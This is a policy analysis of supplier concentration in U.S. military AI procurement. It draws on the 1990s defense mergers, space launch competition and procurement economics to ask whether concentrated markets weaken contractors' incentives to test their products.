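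**Autonomy software.** The Air Force buys these jets and the software that flies them separately. Six vendors hold software contracts: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money in June to speed up their work, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The service may cut those three to two or one after six months, according to an official cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force plans to choose a primary provider by summer 2027, which would bring the index for the first batch of aircraft close to 1.

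A high concentration index may do less harm here than elsewhere. The government owns the technical standard that connects the software to the aircraft, and every vendor must follow it so that one company's software can run on another's jet. For six years, the U.S. Air Force can buy a license from any of the six vendors, and it pays the full fee only if the software meets its operators' needs. If this works as planned, the Air Force could replace a poor supplier fairly cheaply. However, the losing vendors may no longer have a competitive product after a year or two without funding.

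**Data integration.** Palantir and Anduril are strongest in software that combines information from many sensors and databases. The Army is building a new network for its commanders, and Anduril and Lockheed Martin spent nearly a year developing rival versions of its data layer, the software through which sensors, weapons and applications share information. The Army chose Anduril in June 2026. In October it awarded the company a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026).

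The Army chose Anduril over the country's largest defense contractor, but the competition was for the whole market, and Anduril now has all of it. Anduril said in its announcement that "no single company should control" every element of the system. Other firms can connect their products to the data layer, but that layer is Anduril's software.

Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which brings together the military's data and helps commanders choose targets. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029, almost three times the original budget. Every branch of the armed forces has bought Palantir software, and the Army has combined its many Palantir contracts into one large agreement. No public figure exists for total military spending on data integration, so Palantir's share is unknown.

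Four makers of general-purpose models, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, received the 2025 agreements to build AI agents for the Pentagon. According to Toh and Ayoub, the department had certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for its classified systems by March 2026. If those were the only two, units working with classified data had two suppliers to choose from instead of four. The Pentagon made further agreements with model makers in 2026, so these counts may be out of date. Because the four companies sell mainly to businesses and the public, the Pentagon cannot count on having the bargaining power it has over a missile maker.

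Most of these systems need rented cloud computing power. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon contract worth up to $9 billion, and the Pentagon had awarded about $1 billion of that by March 2026. The intelligence agencies use the same four companies and IBM, under contracts reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years.

A single contract can change market shares in a small segment such as data labeling. Since 2021 the Army has paid Scale AI more than $100 million to label the images and other data used to train AI. In 2025 a rival start-up, Enabled Intelligence, won a labeling contract worth up to $700 million from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

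### Gaps in the data

These estimates omit several kinds of spending. Pentagon agencies with intelligence missions can keep their AI spending classified, and the military's lists of its AI systems are secret. Hyatt cites research finding that classified contracts made up only 1.4 percent of Pentagon contract spending from 1985 to 2001. The proportion is probably higher for AI, because intelligence agencies are among its main military users.

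Even unclassified spending is hard to divide into AI and everything else. The Pentagon's $13.4 billion request for autonomous systems includes airframes and engines as well as software, but leaves out AI built into other weapons. If a $20 million aircraft contains $1 million of AI software, an analyst could reasonably count either amount, and the aircraft maker's share of the AI market would be very different depending on the choice.

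The federal contract database that Hyatt used also lists only prime contractors. If a drone maker pays another company for its software, all the money appears under the drone maker's name.

### Technical ties between suppliers

Several defense AI firms depend on one another. Saildrone, which makes uncrewed boats, and Shield AI, which makes drones and the software to fly them, both rely on Palantir for key components, according to Toh and Ayoub. Anthropic has supplied its models to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. Companies including Oracle, Scale AI and the drone boat maker Saronic have joined a program to integrate Anduril's Lattice software into their products, according to *New monopoly?*, a Responsible Statecraft opinion article critical of the industry.

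Suppose five companies each sell a fifth of the Pentagon's drones. The index is 0.20. If three of them use the same company's targeting software and the other two write their own, the index for targeting software is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.44. A fault in the shared software could affect 60 percent of the drones. If testers rejected a drone from one of the three companies, the Pentagon might replace it with a drone from another that had the same fault.

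Shared software also has advantages. Testers can examine it once instead of three times, and a correction can reach every product that uses it. Drones from different makers are easier to connect when they use the same software.

### The Palantir-Anduril consortium

In December 2024, Palantir and Anduril announced a consortium to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI. They planned to combine Palantir's Maven Smart System with Anduril's Lattice and add more companies later, according to C4ISRNET, a defense technology outlet. The Financial Times reported that SpaceX, OpenAI, Saronic and Scale AI might join and that the group would bid jointly for contracts. Responsible Statecraft called this a sign that the firms intended to collude.

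Joint bidding reduces competition when both firms could have bid separately. If each lacks half of what a contract requires, they can together make an offer that neither could have made alone. There was some overlap between Palantir and Anduril, since Defense One's *Are AI defense firms about to eat the Pentagon?* described their battlefield data products as "somewhat competing." In the same week, Palantir also expanded a partnership with Shield AI, which competes with Anduril in software for piloting drones.

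The two leaders, Palantir and Anduril, were already working together on TITAN, an Army targeting system for which Palantir is the main contractor. In September 2026 Anduril received a $65 million order for TITAN hardware (Singsit 2026, *Anduril wins $65m US Army contract to build TITAN hardware*). A company that earns money from a partner's program has some reason not to attack it, though prime contractors have long worked as each other's subcontractors and still competed for the next contract.

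Some members of Congress worried about concentration. C4ISRNET reported that in the week of the announcement, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, introduced a bill to require open competition for AI and data integration programs with annual contracts worth at least $50 million. Warren said the Pentagon had put all its eggs "in one giant Silicon Valley basket."

### Shared investors

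Some investors have stakes in several suppliers. Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir and chairs its board, and his venture firm, Founders Fund, was an early investor in Anduril. Responsible Statecraft also lists Scale AI, OpenAI and SpaceX among the companies he has funded. Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder, invested early in Anduril too. Scale AI also has a corporate investor, Meta, which bought 49 percent of the company and hired its chief executive.

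An investor with stakes in two rival firms has less to gain when they compete. Suppose a fund owns 10 percent of each, and one firm takes a contract from the other that would have earned either of them $50 million in profit. The fund gains $5 million on one stake and loses $5 million on the other. If the firms cut their prices to compete for the contract, the fund would lose money overall.

Economists disagree about how much shared ownership affects what companies do. Managers usually want their own firm to win, and a fund with a small stake may have little say in which contracts the firm bids for. Responsible Statecraft gives no example of an investor discouraging a bid. Adjusting the HHI for shared ownership requires knowing the size of each investor's stake, which private companies such as Anduril do not have to publish.

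## What the defense mergers of the 1990s changed

High concentration harms testing only if it changes how the Pentagon buys or what its suppliers deliver. The best evidence comes from the 1990s, when mergers made some weapons markets far more concentrated within a few years and left others almost unchanged.

### The last supper

In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited the heads of the largest contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who then ran Martin Marietta, asked Aspin why they were there. Aspin told him he would find out in about 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it, as Augustine recalled in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023).

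Aspin's deputy, William Perry, then showed the 20 to 25 guests a graph indicating that the shrinking defense budget could not support them all. He predicted that some would go out of business and encouraged mergers, according to Mullins (2025) in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper. A Pentagon study that year had found a need for two fighter makers instead of five and one bomber maker instead of three, according to *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

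The Pentagon let companies choose their own merger partners but offered to reimburse some restructuring costs. Because the mergers led to job losses, the policy became known as "payoffs for layoffs." By late 1998 the Pentagon estimated that seven mergers had saved it $2.1 billion, and it expected the total to reach $3.3 billion by 2000. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) confirmed that some of the restructuring had cut operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but found no feasible way to calculate the exact savings.

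Mullins argues that the industry would have consolidated without the dinner. In 1992 another Pentagon official had already told executives that mergers were inevitable. By one estimate she cites, the number of companies supplying key defense sectors fell from about 118,000 to 38,000 between 1982 and 1987. Military aircraft had 11 prime contractors in 1960 and three by the time Birkler (2003) studied that industry. Mullins also cites research finding that defense mergers followed the general pace of American mergers more closely than they followed defense spending. She accepts that the Pentagon's encouragement may have sped up the consolidation and protected some deals from antitrust challenges they deserved. Perry later called the consolidation unnecessary and undesirable.

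### From 51 primes to five

In the best-known summary of the mergers, from the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), 51 aerospace and defense prime contractors became five. But *Evaluating Consolidation and the Threat of Monopolies Within Industrial Sectors* (Hunter, Sanders and Huitink, 2018) cites a fall from 50 to six between 1993 and 2000, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What’s Left of the Defense Industry* starts from roughly 75 major aerospace-related companies in 1980.

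The figure of five leaves out some firms that make whole weapons. The Pentagon's report lists 11 current prime contractors across major weapons categories, including the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls and the truck maker Oshkosh. Counts by category are more useful for judging how much choice the Pentagon has.

| Weapons category | Suppliers in 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
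| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Helicopters and other rotary-wing aircraft | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The columns add up to 62 suppliers in 1990, 31 in 1998 and 25 in 2020, counting a firm once for each category it supplied. Most of the decline happened in the first eight years. If missile makers had equal market shares, the drop from 13 to three would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) from 0.08 to 0.33.

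Even these counts are uncertain. In March 1998 GAO found only two companies competing in fixed-wing aircraft, while the Pentagon's table shows three. The table also lists Boeing and Lockheed as the only makers of launch vehicles in 2020, although SpaceX was already launching military satellites.

By 2022 the Pentagon had reversed its position on mergers. Its report recommended closer scrutiny of them and more help for new suppliers, and warned that concentration could weaken a contractor's incentive to perform well. That February, Lockheed dropped its bid for the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block it (Heritage Foundation, 2022). The Pentagon can only advise on such cases because the antitrust agencies decide whether to challenge a merger.

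The report also shows that there is little competition for the largest purchases. The Pentagon historically awarded only 15 to 40 percent of its contract money for major weapons and electronic equipment competitively, compared with a little over half for all purchases.

### Separating the effect of mergers from everything else

A much better product can cause both market concentration and uncompetitive awards, so finding the two together does not prove that concentration reduced competition. If one company invents a much better radar, for example, it will take most of the market, and the Pentagon may stop asking for other offers because no other radar is as good.

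Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, got around this problem by sorting 4.3 million Pentagon contract actions from 1985 to 2001 into 97 product markets, such as guided missiles, ammunition and medical services. They looked at four large mergers: Northrop with Grumman in 1994, Lockheed with Martin Marietta in 1995, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and Raytheon with Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments' defense business, also in 1997. The same merger could transform one market and barely affect another, depending on how much each partner already sold in that market.

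For two firms with market shares *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, the predicted rise in the index is

(*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>)² − *s*<sub>1</sub>² − *s*<sub>2</sub>² = 2*s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>.

The prediction uses average shares from the three years before the merger, so nothing that happens afterwards can influence it. Carril and Duggan illustrate it with Lockheed and Martin Marietta:

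| Market | Lockheed's share | Martin Marietta's share | Predicted rise in HHI | Actual rise the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.02% | 20.68% | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta removed a real competitor from the markets for guided missiles and research, but not from the market for guns and similar weapons, where Martin Marietta was a big seller and Lockheed sold almost nothing. Carril and Duggan estimated how concentration affected contracts by using only the changes in concentration predicted from the mergers, a method economists call instrumental variables. They also allowed for permanent differences between markets and for changes that affected all markets in the same year.

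Companies might still have chosen to merge because they expected less competition in their markets. A failed merger provides a check on this. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman announced a merger in July 1997 but abandoned it a year later, after the Justice Department challenged it. If expectations were driving the results, uncompetitive awards should have risen in the markets where this merger would have increased concentration, but they did not. Carril and Duggan also generated random imaginary mergers between large contractors, and few of these showed an effect on competition as statistically strong as that of the real mergers.

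### Fewer bids, but no clear rise in cost

If two firms that each hold 10 percent of a market merge, the index rises by 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02. According to Carril and Duggan's main estimate, this raises the share of contract money awarded without competition, or after only one company made an offer, by 6.8 percentage points. The average share was 42 percent, so this is an increase of about a sixth. The simple correlation between concentration and uncompetitive awards was only about an eighth as strong as this estimated effect, probably in part because markets with little competition attract new firms.

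The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 12 points for the same merger. It also describes small changes in mostly unconcentrated markets, with an average index of 0.065. The same formula would predict an impossible rise of 170 points in a market that goes from two equal suppliers to one, so it is a poor guide to the most concentrated parts of military AI.

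Across all contractors, the share of contract actions awarded competitively rose from 70.5 percent in 1990 to 77.4 percent in 2000. The mergers held competition back relative to this overall rise in the markets they affected most.

The form of the contracts also changed. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier agrees on a price and absorbs any overrun. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the supplier's allowable costs and adds a fee. In the example above, the share of money in fixed-price contracts falls by 5.1 percentage points from an average of 85 percent. This result is somewhat less certain than the one on competition because it weakened when Carril and Duggan allowed separate trends for goods, services and research.

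A shift to cost-plus contracts puts more of the financial risk on taxpayers, but it isn't obviously bad for testing. A company with a fixed-price contract keeps what it saves by running fewer tests, while a company has less to gain from skipping tests if the government is paying the costs.

With fewer bids and more cost-plus contracts, one might expect the Pentagon to have paid more. Carril and Duggan looked for this in three ways and did not find it:

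- Contract spending fell in the markets that the mergers affected most, relative to the others. The data did not record quantities, however, so the Pentagon could have paid higher prices for fewer items.
- Contract modifications became less common in those markets. Terminations, in which the government ends a contract early, seem to have become less common as well, though this result was weaker.
- Among 194 major weapons programs, costs at the merged contractors were 1 to 2 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

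The comparison of major programs does not rule out a sizable cost increase. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 10 percent to a rise of about 13 percent, and a 10 percent rise on a $10 billion program would be $1 billion. The mergers could also have allowed rivals that did not merge to charge more, in which case the comparison would understate the effect.

Carril and Duggan's preferred explanation for why prices did not rise is the Pentagon's buyer power. Lockheed Martin got about 70 percent of its revenue from the US government, and a company that overcharges on one program risks losing the next. Carril and Duggan inferred this power from the absence of a price increase and did not measure it directly. Savings from the mergers could also have offset higher profit margins, which would fit GAO's finding that restructuring had reduced some operating costs.

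If buyer power is the right explanation, the result may not apply to military AI. Palantir and the makers of general-purpose models have large commercial businesses, so they have less to lose by displeasing the Pentagon than Lockheed did. Anduril is more like Lockheed, since nearly all of its products are for defense and security agencies.

### What cost data cannot show about quality

Carril and Duggan had no data on whether the weapons worked, and they did not measure safety, test results, or whether large contractors had gained more influence over the officials who supervise them. They acknowledge that a contractor facing less competition might keep its price the same and "cut back on, say, field testing." The government would then pay the same amount for a worse product, and nobody could detect the change from the cost figures.

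They regard the drop in contract modifications and terminations as partial evidence against a decline in quality, but terminations can also fall because the buyer has no other supplier. If only one company can supply a vehicle, an Army program office may keep a disappointing contract rather than go without the vehicle. The pessimistic argument predicts this kind of lock-in, which would look the same in the data as better performance.

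In April 1998, GAO found little evidence that consolidation had harmed military programs, but many of the mergers were too recent for any harm to have appeared.

Later research has looked at performance more directly, with mixed results. In their 2018 paper, Hunter and colleagues linked consolidation to more frequent breaches of contract cost ceilings and to fewer terminations. The journal version, *What does consolidation mean for performance?*, instead linked concentration to more terminations and found no connection with how often costs breached the ceiling, although the breaches that did occur were larger. These differences suggest that the results depend heavily on how researchers build the statistical model. Both versions also report only correlations, with nothing like Carril and Duggan's predicted changes to separate cause from effect.

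Terminations are hard to interpret. They may mean that suppliers in concentrated markets perform worse, as the journal version assumes. They may also mean that the Pentagon can still refuse a bad product, which it must be able to do for testing to matter.

Ownership may also affect performance. *Barbarians on Capitol Hill?* (Brogaard, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines government contractors owned by private equity funds. These contractors won more work, crowded out competitors and made their markets more concentrated, but they also had longer delays and larger cost overruns. This supports the pessimistic view that a growing supplier may not be a better one. However, the study covers contractors of all kinds, and private equity funds usually buy established companies, while venture capital funds invest in new ones.

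Antitrust enforcement can also worsen contract performance. *Antitrust Enforcement and Product Market Dynamics*, by Brogaard, Coviello and colleagues, examined what happened after the Justice Department filed antitrust suits involving government purchases between 2001 and 2021. Other contractors in those markets, especially small ones, gained business. But delivery and costs got worse on complex projects, possibly because the new suppliers lacked the expertise or the suits had disrupted working relationships. Neither got worse on simple purchases. Most of the suits concerned bid rigging and very few concerned mergers, so the study is better evidence about replacing an established supplier than about blocking a merger.

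None of this research measured how thoroughly anyone tested the products. Mullins argues that the focus on mergers distracts from another cause of the Pentagon's troubles, the loss of skilled staff to manage its purchases. A government without enough engineers would struggle to check its suppliers' work, however many suppliers it had.

### Space launch: a monopoly and its challenger

Rockets offer a rare chance to compare a monopoly with a new competitor, because everyone can see whether a launch succeeded. In the 1990s Boeing developed the Delta IV family of rockets and Lockheed the Atlas V family to launch military satellites, and both companies expected commercial customers to share the cost. By 2002 worldwide commercial demand had "dropped essentially to nothing," according to the Commission on the Future of the United States Aerospace Industry's *Final Report*, and the business plan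 no longer worked.

In December 2006 the two companies combined their launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Federal Trade Commission expected this to reduce competition but allowed it, with conditions, because the Pentagon considered it good for national security. The Pentagon now had one supplier, but ULA kept both rockets in production, so a fault in one would not ground every military satellite.

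ULA completed its 100th launch in October 2015 without losing a satellite. The worst lapse came in 2007, when a leaking valve left two reconnaissance satellites in a lower orbit than planned. By the calculation used earlier for weapons trials, 100 launches without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 3 percent. A monopoly can therefore deliver a very reliable product. ULA had strong reasons to be reliable, since a single explosion could publicly destroy a satellite worth more than $1 billion. The Air Force also paid for extensive checks, many under cost-plus contracts, and had its own engineers review the rockets.

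The launches were expensive, and SpaceX offered to do them for much less with its Falcon 9. It first had to persuade the Air Force to certify the rocket. In January 2014 SpaceX completed the three successful flights that its certification agreement required. Three successes are very weak evidence of reliability, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 percent, so the Air Force also examined the design, the factory and the company's procedures. Meanwhile, the Air Force had ordered 36 rocket cores, or main stages, from ULA without competing offers. SpaceX sued in April 2014 and dropped the case in January 2015, after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition.

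The Air Force certified the Falcon 9 in May 2015, about five months later than planned. It said the work had taken 150 people, more than $60 million and some 2,800 separate tasks. Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff, had reviewed the process that spring and found that SpaceX and the Air Force disagreed about what certification meant. SpaceX expected the Air Force to trust much of its commercial experience, while Air Force staff were going through the design in detail and asking for changes. Welch thought the staff's review went further than the policy had intended.

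A month after certification, a Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the International Space Station broke apart in flight. SpaceX blamed a strut from an outside supplier that had failed far below its rated strength. In September 2016 another Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad and destroyed a commercial satellite. Two years of close inspection had not prevented either loss, though the inspection may still have been useful, because nobody knows which faults it did catch. The losses weaken the claim that the Air Force was merely being bureaucratic.

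The Air Force was in a strong position to demand SpaceX's data because it had a reliable alternative in ULA and could refuse to buy until it was satisfied. Having studied the original design, its engineers could also review later changes more quickly by concentrating on what was new. SpaceX first flew an upgraded Falcon 9 in December 2015, and the Air Force extended the certification to it in January 2016. Testers of military AI would need similar access to avoid starting again after each software update.

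Competition developed slowly even after SpaceX was certified. When the Air Force invited offers to launch a GPS satellite, ULA declined to bid, and SpaceX, the only bidder, won the $82.7 million contract in April 2016. In Carril and Duggan's data, that award would have counted as uncompetitive.

In April 2025 the Space Force, which had taken over military launches, divided 54 planned missions among three companies: 28 for SpaceX, 19 for ULA and seven for Blue Origin. By number of missions, the concentration index is 0.41, well below the 1 of ULA's monopoly but more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The Space Force has also moved several GPS satellites from ULA to SpaceX because ULA's new Vulcan rocket was late. If SpaceX's rivals fall further behind, the military could again depend on a single launch company, and SpaceX earns most of its money from other customers.

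## Whether competition makes suppliers deliver better systems

Whether competition improves military AI depends on how much of a product's quality the Pentagon can see and what it does when it finds a problem. A firm that has to lower its price can either work more efficiently or leave out something the buyer will not notice. Leaving something out is easier to hide in targeting software than in a rocket, because a failed launch is public, while cut corners in software can go unnoticed for years.

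### What a contract leaves out

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle everything that may matter later. A drone contract can state the range, payload, price and delivery date, and an inspector can check each of them. It can also require the software to recognize 95 percent of the tanks in a set of test images. But nobody can list every situation the drone may encounter in war and specify what it should do in each. The contract could require "thorough" testing, but a court would struggle to decide whether the supplier had complied.

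Safety often falls into this gap because it depends on rare events, which a short acceptance test will usually miss.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modeled what a contractor does in this situation. The contractor can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The product's value to society, *B*, and its production cost, *C*, are then

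*B* = *B*<sub>0</sub> − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)

*C* = *C*<sub>0</sub> − *c*(*e*)

Here *B*<sub>0</sub> and *C*<sub>0</sub> are the value and cost of the basic product in the contract. Cost-cutting saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by an amount worth *b*(*e*), and improvements add *β*(*i*), net of their costs. The contractor and the government can both observe these amounts, but neither can prove them in court, so the contract cannot cover them.

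Society does best if the contractor stops cutting costs when one more dollar of effort saves only a dollar after subtracting the lost quality, or *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1. The contractor keeps the savings but does not bear the loss of quality, so it goes too far, cutting until *c*′(*e*) = 1. It also improves the product too little. It must bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement, and in the model it gets half of the gain, so it stops at ½*β*′(*i*) = 1 instead of *β*′(*i*) = 1.

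Suppose a contractor that spends *e* million dollars on cutting costs saves 4√*e* million and makes the product worth *e* million less to the military. The best choice for society is *e* = 1, which saves $4 million at a cost of $1 million in effort and $1 million in quality. The contractor chooses *e* = 4, spending $4 million to save $8 million and making the product worth $4 million less to the military. Compared with the best choice for society, the contractor earns an extra $1 million and the military loses an extra $3 million.

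Hart and colleagues nevertheless concluded that private companies should make weapons. They thought that "well-specified performance requirements" could largely protect quality, and that private firms had stronger reasons to innovate than government employees. The argument about innovation probably applies to AI too, but the one about requirements is much weaker for software that recognizes targets than for a missile.

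Even a clear contract has little effect if the buyer doesn't enforce it. Hart and colleagues describe an immigration detention center in Elizabeth, New Jersey, whose private operator, ESMOR, told guards not to share information with immigration officials working there. ESMOR also encouraged the immigration agency to reassign an officer who had complained about the center, several months before a riot. A government report found that ESMOR had sometimes broken its contract and that the agency had not done all it could to enforce it.

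Hart and colleagues' model has a single contractor, and they called the absence of competition perhaps its most important omission. If buyers can judge quality and many suppliers compete at every level of it, a firm that cuts quality has to accept a lower price, so the most profitable choice for the firm is also the best one for society. They expected competition to work well for schools but less well for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has withheld care to save money. The Pentagon is closer to the patient's position when it buys autonomy software, because it also has trouble judging quality.

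### When skipping tests pays

A simple calculation, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows what a rival supplier could change. A firm can save $20 million by skipping tests. The chance that the government detects the resulting problem is 0.6, and the firm has $100 million of future business at stake, counted as profit. If the Pentagon acts on a failure half the time, the firm's expected loss is

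0.6 × 0.5 × $100 million = $30 million.

This loss is more than the firm would save by skipping the tests, so it runs them. If the Pentagon acts only one time in ten, the expected loss is $6 million, which is less than the firm would save, so it makes more money by skipping them.

The calculation includes all four conditions for a useful test. The 0.6 combines the testers' access to the system with their independence and skill. If they get the data they need 75 percent of the time, and find the problem in 80 percent of those cases, they detect it 60 percent of the time. The one-half combines the chance that results reach the decision-makers with the chance that they can refuse the product. Because the probabilities multiply, one weak condition can remove most of the deterrent. Even if testers detected every problem, the expected loss would be only $10 million if the Pentagon acted one time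 in ten.

| How often the Pentagon acts on a failure | Expected loss with $100 million at stake | Expected loss with $50 million at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $60 million | $30 million |
| One time in two | $30 million | $15 million |
| One time in three | $20 million | $10 million |
| One time in ten | $6 million | $3 million |

Competition affects this calculation in two opposite ways. A rival that could take over the work makes it easier for the Pentagon to refuse a bad product. But rivals also share the orders and push down profits, so each firm has less to lose. When a firm has $100 million at stake, testing is worthwhile if the Pentagon would refuse a bad product at least one time in three. With $50 million at stake, that rises to two times in three. A second supplier therefore gives a firm more reason to test only if it raises the chance of refusal by a larger factor than it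 reduces the profits at stake.

The calculation leaves out reasons to test other than avoiding punishment. Tests find faults while they are still cheap to fix, and many engineers care whether their product endangers soldiers.

### More bidders, lower prices, weaker firms

*Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on competition and performance. It studies about 86,000 Pentagon contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000 each. Contracting officers must normally advertise a contract on a public website if they expect it to exceed $25,000, but may choose whether to advertise smaller ones. A $24,000 contract is otherwise much like a $26,000 one, so a sudden change in results at the threshold most likely comes from the advertising.

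Advertising a contract brought in about 60 percent more bids and lowered the price by 6 percent on average, but it also made cost overruns 7 percent more likely and delays 8 percent more likely. The effect on overruns and delays may be larger. In a comparison limited to firms with several contracts, the likelihood of overruns rose by 7.6 percentage points and that of delays by 5.0, and only about one contract in ten had overruns to begin with.

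Performance worsened mainly because advertising changed which firms won. When Carril and colleagues compared contracts held by the same firm, they found no clear effect of advertising on overruns or delays, even though the number of bids still rose. Advertising attracted firms that performed worse, and some of them won. In their model, the selection of these weaker firms accounts for 77 percent of the additional overruns. Winners of advertised contracts were also 14 percent less likely to be small businesses, so a shift toward small firms does not explain the worse performance.

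The harm was concentrated in the most complex quarter of purchases, where advertising raised the total cost even though it lowered the initial price more than it did for simple goods. For simple goods such as fuel and lumber, advertising lowered the total cost even after overruns.

This problem might be even worse for autonomy software, which is more complex than the medical services and housekeeping at the complex end of this study's scale. But the study covers no weapon systems, excludes research and development, and doesn't measure safety or whether the product worked. Almost all of its contracts went to the lowest quote that met the technical requirements, so its results apply to competition on price.

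Officials gave poor performance little weight when deciding whether to advertise a contract. Carril and colleagues estimate that an expected price cut of 10 percent made an official 3.7 percentage points more likely to advertise, while an expected 10 percent increase in overruns made the official only 0.4 points less likely. One possible reason is that some agencies have different staff for awarding and managing contracts, so the people who see a supplier's failures don't choose the next supplier.

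A skilled buyer can get some of the price benefits of competition with few bidders. *Winning by Default* (Kang and Miller, 2021) examined federal IT contracts worth between $150,000 and $1 million. Its model predicted an average of 1.6 bids when officials negotiated and 4.3 in a sealed-bid auction. Officials gained little from finding more bidders because they could negotiate away much of the existing bidders' excess profit. This weakens the claim that a buyer with few suppliers must overpay, but the study did not examine quality.

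### When a firm's record counts

Acea, a power and water utility serving the Rome area, tried a different kind of competition after several deadly accidents. In October 2007 its engineers began auditing contractors on 136 points of safety and quality, including machinery, materials and worksite protection. The contracts already allowed penalties, but Acea had never enforced them because Italian courts were so inefficient. In the first months, when contractors did not know the audits' purpose, they complied with only about 25 percent of the points inspected.

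That December, Acea announced that a contractor's audit score would count for 25 percent in future award decisions and price for the rest. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, found that compliance rose above 80 percent before the first auction under the new rules and then settled at about 90 percent. Blackouts became rarer and shorter than at comparable utilities, and Acea paid no more for the work overall.

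The audits were the same before and after the announcement, so the chance of detection hardly changed. Contractors improved because they could now lose work over a bad result. This may also explain why Carril and colleagues found so little change within firms. Small Pentagon contracts went to the lowest acceptable quote, so firms had less to gain from a good record.

The Rome results do not transfer easily to autonomous weapons. An inspector can see whether a trench has proper supports, but not whether a neural network will recognize an ambulance in fog. Contractors improved most on the items with the most weight in the score, so they might well neglect anything the score omits. The method also suits buyers that award many similar contracts, and while the Pentagon orders small drones every few months, it rarely chooses a new combat aircraft.

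New companies have no record to judge, so Acea gave them the average score of the other bidders. Francesco Decarolis, who co-wrote the study, told the European Union's research service CORDIS that the rating of new entrants still needed fine-tuning. Contractors strongly opposed the scoring system, and Acea's new managers dropped it after 36 auctions. The managers kept the audits and let inspectors stop work after major violations, and compliance stayed high.

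American law generally requires agencies to consider a firm's past performance when they choose suppliers in larger negotiated purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors*. This lets officials act on test results, as long as someone has recorded them honestly and another firm can do the work.

### Whether size helps

A large supplier can spread the cost of testing over more sales. A $30 million simulator would add $100,000 to the cost of each drone for a firm that sells 300, but $1,000 for a firm that sells 30,000. A small company competing on price therefore has a strong reason to do without one.

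The government can remove much of this advantage by owning the test range and opening it to every bidder, as it did for small drones at Fort Benning. A large supplier that can afford tests may also lack a reason to run them. If the Pentagon cannot refuse its product, the supplier can save $20 million by skipping tests, just as a small one can.

Large, established firms may also care more about the future. Suppose a supplier makes a profit of $10 million a year from the Pentagon and values each year's profit at 90 percent of the previous year's. Its business is then worth $10 million ÷ (1 − 0.9), or $100 million. If its owners are impatient and value each year's profit at only half of the previous year's, the business is worth $20 million to them. With the Pentagon acting half the time, the expected loss from skipping tests then falls from $30 million to $6 million, the same as if the owners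 were patient but the Pentagon acted only one time in ten. Venture investors who plan to sell their shares within a few years could have this effect, unless the next owners will pay more for a firm with a good record.

The main weakness of the reputation argument is that it depends on customers learning about failures. Far fewer people would hear about a drone choosing the wrong target in a classified exercise than about a rocket exploding. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that audits and purchasing standards can reward responsible AI companies, but their approach relies on standardized disclosure. They also accept that market forces alone may not protect the public. A bad reputation also does a supplier little harm if the Pentagon has nobody else to buy from.

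### Whether rivals rush each other

Rivalry can harm testing if the first company to field a product gets the trained users, the operational data and the follow-on orders. Suppose skipping six months of tests raises a firm's chance of winning a new contract from 50 to 70 percent, and the contract is worth $100 million in profit. That adds $20 million in expected profit to the $20 million the firm saves, so an expected loss of $30 million no longer deters it. If its rival also skips the tests, neither gains an advantage, and the Pentagon must choose between two poorly tested products.

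The Pentagon encourages speed. The Department of War describes its Drone Dominance program as a shift from multiyear cycles to six-month sprints. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the program's backers said that winning companies would work with frontline units and improve their drones in weekly or monthly cycles. This can help soldiers find faults quickly, though each change calls for new tests.

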